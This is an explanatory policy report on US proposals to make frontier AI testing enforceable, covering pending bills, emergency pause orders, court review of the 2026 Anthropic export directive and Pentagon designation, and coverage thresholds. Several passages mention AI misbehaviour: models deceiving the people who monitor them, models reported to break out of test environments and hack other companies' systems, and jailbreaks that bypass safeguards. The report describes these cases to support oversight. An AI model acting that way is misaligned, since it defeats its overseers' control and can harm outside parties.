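# How governments could enforce frontier AI testing: agency roles, penalties and court review of emergency pauses

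## Frontier AI testing and the proposals to make it enforceable

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots and coding agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can calculate that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.

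Pre-release testing, or evaluation, means probing a frontier AI model in a structured way to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The tests discussed here are for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of mass death, mass injury or very large property damage. Congress has not passed any law that requires developers to run these tests or lets an agency stop a release over bad results. Since September 2025, several members of Congress and one developer have proposed such a law, but they disagree about who should run the tests and who should decide what happens after a bad result.

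### What the tests look for

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page presenting its Advanced AI Framework, lists four frequently cited dangers: biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control and automated AI research.

Biology testers assess whether a model would make it substantially easier to build a biological weapon, counting only help that a person could not get elsewhere. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk to exclude information that anyone can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders also want that ability, so a high score is hard to interpret.

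Loss of control covers a model that acts outside its developer's control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it. Automated research, in which an AI system designs its own successors, is a less direct danger because it harms nobody in itself but could speed up the other three risks. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have the government track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would do the tracking.

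The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows fairly well how legislators want AI systems tested. It calls for "red teams" of experts who attack a system as a skilled criminal or hostile state would, using jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) at least as good as those the developer should expect in the real world.

### Why a developer might test too little

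Thorough testing takes time and staff, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the loss falls on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. So even a conscientious developer has some reason to stop testing earlier than the public would like and to interpret worrying results favorably.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer writes a safety framework describing how it identifies its own risk thresholds, then reviews the results itself to decide whether to deploy the model or use it internally.

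Outsiders also see little of what happens inside the companies. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that developers had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The letter is a piece of advocacy and describes no incident in detail. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, likewise describes models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A rule that applied only on release day would come too late for such cases, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

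Many developers test voluntarily, and some have asked for regulation, but a promise binds only the company that makes it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. He compared the situation to social media, where in his view Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

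### Four ways to enforce a testing rule

A civil penalty is a fine for breaking a rule, imposed without a criminal conviction. For example, a developer that misses the deadline for a legally required annual outside audit would owe money for each day until the audit happens.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If the same developer pays the fine and still keeps the auditors out, the regulator can ask a judge to order it to let them in. Disobeying the order is contempt of court, which carries its own punishments.

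A licence requirement reverses the default by barring a developer from releasing a model until a regulator approves it, much as a US drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

An emergency pause order suspends or restricts a model immediately. For example, an assessor might find that a model that has been on sale for a month can be made to give working instructions for producing a pathogen. The government would order the developer to cut off access that day, and the two sides would argue about the evidence afterwards.

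Penalties and injunctions normally require a developer to have broken a rule. A pause can also apply to a developer that followed the rules, since the one in the last example may have run every test the law required and still missed something. This is a good reason to have pauses as well as penalties and injunctions, and several of the proposals include both.

Any pre-release check also depends on whether the examiner can finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model but cannot block its release, and the developer may ship if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute points out that this requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. If the agency were understaffed, developers could wait for the deadline to pass and release models without a completed evaluation.

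### The main US proposals

The first proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate text, the developer of an advanced system must join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. A developer that refuses may not deploy the system. The programme gives the developer a formal report on the risks, but the text sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could deploy the system even if the report was very bad.

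Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would give the government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By October, the company was showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill based on the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft appears narrower than the framework because it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk, but Anthropic says the two represent the same proposals.

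The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released the 269-page draft in June. Seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced its frontier-oversight core as a bill, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. The July version requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor that judges whether a developer controls its risks adequately.

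ARI objected that this version left the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. That is ordinarily true, but the Secretary of Commerce could override the developer by issuing an emergency order, only on the ground that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

On the day that bill appeared, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill is indirectly relevant to testing because a pause order has little effect if the developer has no way to carry it out.

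Three more proposals were under discussion by the first week of December 2026: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revision of the FRONTIER Act by Trahan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models.

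The proposals differ most on who tests models and what standards the models must meet. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government safety standards before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. MONITOR would require approval before release and rely on IVOs for the assessments. Hashim regards the approval requirement as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim ranks it the least prescriptive. Hashim thinks SAFE is the strongest but sees a serious flaw in its timing, because the emergency power would start almost immediately while most other measures would wait 18 months.

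| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Introduced; referred to the Senate Commerce Committee | No deployment without joining an Energy Department testing programme |
| Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic | June 2026 | Company proposal; draft bill shown to lawmakers | Independent evaluation, with government power to block dangerous deployments |
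| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July version | Obernolte, with Trahan and four others | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it | Developers' own frameworks, private assessors and emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan | Public by early December 2026 | Obernolte not formally on it; talks continue | Private assessors and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards |
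| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | 23 July 2026 | Introduced | Developers must be able to throttle or shut down their systems |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Outline 19 November, draft text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | 3 December 2026 | Introduced | A licence before release |

None of these proposals is law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were then still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.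 The dates of the two newest proposals come from press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

A federal law can preempt state laws, meaning it overrides them on the subjects it covers. The question of whether to preempt has shaped the bills as much as testing has, because California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models' risks. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan has cited the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for signing on.

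Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. The preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act was narrower but had no expiry date. Under it, states could not impose new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI. The official summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of statute the clause is meant to address.

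The usual argument for a single federal rule is that a developer releases one model to the whole country and should not have to satisfy a different auditor in each state. Obernolte's summary of the bill mentions avoiding a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) adds that Congress, rather than the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

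ARI replied that preemption in the July bill would begin at once, while the market of private assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support at least part of this. States would lose their power to add rules on the first day, but the regulator would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. ARI also feared that the bill, if loosely drafted, could preempt state laws that protect patients and consumers.

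By December the sponsors had changed position, and none of the three newest texts preempts stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Anthropic would accept preemption of state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the safety functions the federal law covers.

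### The light-touch objection

Critics of binding rules fear that they would slow innovation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns of an appetite in Congress for "heavy-handed" regulation and prefers lighter rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing progress. The worry is understandable, because nobody can use a model for good purposes or bad while it waits for an examiner.

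A related objection is that regulation protects the companies already on top. Audits, lawyers and security programmes cost a great deal whatever a company's size, and a firm with billions in revenue can afford them far more easily than a newcomer. One of the largest developers has drafted its own bill, which adds to this concern. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the regulatory proposals of Anthropic's chief executive have met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

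The sponsors answer that their rules would not reach newcomers. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and left startups alone. The bill's text mostly supports this. Its heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least a billion dollars on AI over three years. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would only have to provide transparency reports and give notice of serious incidents. Anthropic's framework also exempts small firms.

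This seems a good answer for startups, but it is weaker for a company about to grow past the threshold, which would face the full burden just as it began to compete with the leaders. It also doesn't address delay at the leading companies. Maloy comes closer to that point when she says that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, which implies that some delay is acceptable.

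Londono also points out that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Of the three newest texts, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

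## How the US government has restrained AI models without a testing law

The Trump administration has restricted AI models without a testing law from Congress. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for 19 days under a law written for exports, and it persuaded OpenAI to release a new model to a short list of customers first. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had tried to cut Anthropic off from defense work over a contract dispute. That dispute had little to do with testing, but the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of how ordinary courts treat a government order against an AI developer.

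### Voluntary review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government's 30 days can also end well before public release. The tests do not cover other risks, such as biological risk and loss of control.

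Taking part is optional. Under one clause of Trump's order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another clause gives nobody a right to sue on the order, so a developer whose review dragged on could not use it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further because the order invokes no statute that would support a permit requirement, and that the courts would quickly block one.

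The agencies had until August 1 to write the framework for these reviews. They met the deadline or came close to it, but the White House decided to keep the framework secret, as De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or what the examiners look for.

### The directive of June 12

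Ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

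The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Press reports gave a partial explanation, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarized in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the models' full cyber abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company, with some caution, as Amazon. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not judge which side was right without the evidence.

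By the end of June, Mayer Brown had described the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

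Both are awkward fits. People who use Claude send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, but they never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department had no such power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. But the entry that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

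Mayer Brown has doubts about the law, but it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for the fear behind the letter, that foreign intelligence services would exploit the models.

Talks between the company and the government continued for the rest of the month. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model meant for general customers, remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. In a statement published by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the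 two models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Transformer called the decision arbitrary because no formal testing process or agreed threshold lay behind it. That criticism is hard to answer even if the danger was real, because other developers could not know how serious a jailbreak had to be to prompt a letter. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

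### What a court could have done about it

A company that objects to a federal agency's order usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act largely prevents such suits over export controls by exempting the Commerce Department's export-control functions from that law's judicial-review chapter (50 U.S.C. 4821). The same section exempts them from the requirement to give notice and take public comments before making a rule.

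A company can still sue on two narrower grounds. It can claim that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its speech. It can also claim that the agency acted wholly outside the statute, but a good argument about the statute's wording is not enough. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, held that the company had to show a clear and extreme error, and it left the listing in force. The doubts about remote access are serious, but a judge could easily find the department's reading strained without finding an error that extreme.

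Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued anyway. The US company, which has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a judge in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days later, which left very little for a judge to cancel. Short orders are generally difficult to challenge in court because the government can impose one, get what it wants in negotiations and lift it before it has to defend it.

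Congress could limit this kind of improvisation, and the FRONTIER Act has a clause making its own pause procedure exclusive.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shown the government the models' abilities in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the limited release as "bad news". The company did not want government control over early access to become the norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but it called the arrangement the best way to get to a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

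No law required OpenAI to ask, but Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner (2026) uses the phrase in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article about the unpublished framework, and explains his reasoning in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but the government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets early access and tells the company when the model may go on general sale. Developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic two weeks before GPT-5.6.

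Conner thinks secrecy makes this worse. An administration could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, and the public might never find out. Conner offers no evidence that either abuse has happened. He also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

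People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, describes the June 2 order as an involuntary preapproval regime labeled voluntary.

The label seems to describe the effect accurately but to imply a clearer procedure than developers had. Under a normal licensing law, a company knows what to submit, how long the regulator has and where to appeal. A developer dealing with the administration in the summer of 2026 could not count on knowing any of this. But a developer willing to take the risk could legally have released its model without permission, and the government would then have needed to find a law to stop it.

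The administration rejects the idea that it regulates AI. Trump wrote in the executive order that the country leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and promised to work closely with industry so that the best and most secure technology reaches users quickly. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with AI companies over regulating them. In the administration's view, the June 12 letter responded to a specific security risk, and Lutnick lifted the restriction once his department had reassessed that risk. The short duration of both restrictions is fairly consistent with this explanation. But it doesn't explain why the framework has to be secret, since the government could publish the procedure and deadlines while keeping the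 tests classified.

### The accord and the December deadline for auditors

The vice president's remarks marked the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, and an executive order issued the same day made it the official term across federal agencies. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

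The accord had no dates until an early December meeting between the companies and the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

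A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028 or never reports at all. It could also miss the deadline without breaking any law. The June 2 executive order instructs only federal agencies, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request about GPT-5.6. Of these measures, only the June 12 letter legally compelled a developer to do anything, and it was in force for 18 days. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It would probably need Congress to do that, for the same reason that it could not make the June review compulsory.

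The accord may still have some effect. A company that has publicly told the White House it will hire an auditor will be embarrassed if it doesn't, and the accord's deadlines are much sooner than any in the bills. But the government has left itself no lawful way to respond if an auditor finds something alarming, except by improvising again.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. The government can use the supply chain risk label to keep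 a supplier out of sensitive systems because of dangers such as sabotage or spying.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. A formal determination followed on March 3.

Hegseth used two procurement statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in the federal district court for Northern California and the other in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic made much the same claims in each: that the government had retaliated against it for its views, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it the fair procedure guaranteed by the Fifth Amendment, and that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory powers and acted arbitrarily.

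| Stage | Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Ruling on emergency relief | 26 March, for Anthropic (17 days) | 8 April, for the government (30 days) |
| Final ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic (171 days) | 25 September, for the government (200 days) |
| Next step | Government expected to contest it | Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October; case still open in November |

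In California, Judge Rita Lin paused her March injunction for a week so that the government could appeal. Her later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), favored Anthropic on nearly everything. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could reach into its software after delivery through a back door. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin contrasted this with officials' behavior at the time. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and the department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.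 She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

The D.C. Circuit was far more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's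 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit ruled on the use of Claude in the department's own systems, while Lin was also dealing with a ban on unrelated business. But the judges disagreed about what an unpredictable technology lets the government do. At the May hearing, Katsas said that a model might not work as the government wanted, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that this unpredictability and the department's distrust of the company were together reason enough to see a risk. Lin, however, saw no technical reason to single Claude out, because the government had conceded that it was no riskier than any other black-box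 model.

A pause order would raise this disagreement again. A court that accepts unpredictability as a sufficient reason would uphold a pause on almost any frontier model, because nobody can fully predict what one will do. A court that follows Lin would want evidence about the particular model. A regulator with dated test results and no public quarrel with the developer would have a much stronger case in either court than Hegseth had.

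The comparison is limited because a military department choosing its suppliers is not a regulator deciding what the public may buy. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. A pause would do more damage to a developer's business, which should count in the developer's favor when a judge weighs the harms, but the government would be claiming a danger to the whole public. A pause could also be more urgent. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, partly because officials had shown no need for haste. A regulator with fresh evidence that a model gives out working instructions for a pathogen could easily show that need.

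Anthropic would have had trouble getting even this far against the June directive. Several of its victories in California were based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which largely can't be used to challenge export controls, so it would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution.

If Anthropic had sued on June 12 and received a first ruling as quickly as it did from Lin, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. If the ruling had taken as long as the D.C. Circuit's did, it would have come on July 12, after both models were back on sale. A longer pause would leave time for a first ruling, but a developer that lost that ruling could wait more than half a year for a final one. This is one reason to write a timetable for review into the statute.

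## Deciding which developers are covered and what counts as a violation

In June 2026 developers could not know which models the government would restrict or what would prompt it to act. A testing statute has to settle both questions in advance. It needs a coverage test to identify the companies that have duties, and a definition of each violation so that those companies know what a regulator can punish.

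### Computing power and money

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the July FRONTIER Act defines a "frontier developer" as any company, whatever its size, that trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must publish a report on each such model when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.

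Additional duties then depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. A company is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A large company must register, follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period is "very large" and must also retain an IVO.

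The computing threshold is a rough proxy for danger, since models have generally become more capable as developers put more computation into them. The financial thresholds exempt companies that could not afford the auditors. The June draft also had a $50 million revenue floor for every frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a lab that had raised billions from investors but had no product to sell would have been exempt. The July bill dropped that floor for the lowest tier.

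Anthropic (2026) proposes a single tier in its June framework. Every duty would apply to a developer that builds models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The spending threshold is three times the Act's, which is $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. Covering developers that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold probably matters more than any of these numbers, since the Act's upper tiers require both.

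Three invented developers show the effect:

| Invented developer | Largest model (operations) | Money per year, for three years | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established seller | 5 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion revenue, $20 billion AI spending | All duties | All duties |
| Research lab with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | No revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending | Lowest tier only | All duties |
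| Small, efficient firm | 4 × 10²⁵ | $20 million revenue, $60 million AI spending | No duties | No duties |

The research lab has spent $4.5 billion, but without revenue it never counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, so it doesn't need a framework or an auditor. Anthropic's test handles this case better.

Neither test covers a small firm that builds a dangerous model. Suppose such a firm finds a much cheaper way to train, and its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model would exceed Anthropic's lower computing threshold, but the firm would be exempt because it falls below the financial one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order wouldn't apply either, because it covers only frontier models. The bill also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so this firm's model wouldn't legally pose one. The July preemption clause covered AI developers of every size,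 so a state could not have imposed a new duty on the firm to report safety incidents.

Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover this firm would also cover many harmless ones. It might be better to limit the routine duties to big companies and let the emergency power apply to any model the government can show to be dangerous. Small firms would then have almost no compliance costs unless the government used that power.

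### How the lines go out of date, and how to stay under them

If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold and only just above Anthropic's. A year later it would fall below both.

The July bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, raise the thresholds but never lower them. This is odd because the same clause requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If efficient models below the thresholds became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, and it acknowledges that a capability-based threshold may eventually make more sense.

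A capability threshold would cover the small firm, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The law would therefore need an inexpensive screening test for a much larger group of companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards, based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The analogy is limited because an inspector can weigh radioactive material or identify a virus, while testers are still trying to measure how dangerous a model is.

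Developers could also structure their training to stay under a coverage threshold. The simplest way is to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and call the rest a separate project. The July bill addresses this by counting later fine-tuning as part of the original run. But it does not count the computation used to train a teacher model. A company could train a huge model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold, a technique known as distillation. The drafters evidently knew about this technique, because an emergency order extends to later models that learn from a paused model's outputs.

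Splitting the company is harder, since the bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" rather than the usual "directly or indirectly". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That looks like a drafting mistake, and one extra phrase would fix it. It would be harder to cover two companies that share investors and research but are controlled by different owners, neither of which is "very large" if each spends $9 billion.

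### What the law counts as catastrophic

The July FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving help that the public could not get elsewhere with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

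The words "single incident" leave a gap in the bill's coverage. If a model helped twenty people commit separate attacks that killed ten people each, 200 people would die, but no incident would meet the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft did not contain those words, though the state laws do. The restriction keeps the bill from covering ordinary crime, where AI may play some part in thousands of unconnected cases. Adding up deaths over a year from the same model and the same kind of weapon would close most of the gap.

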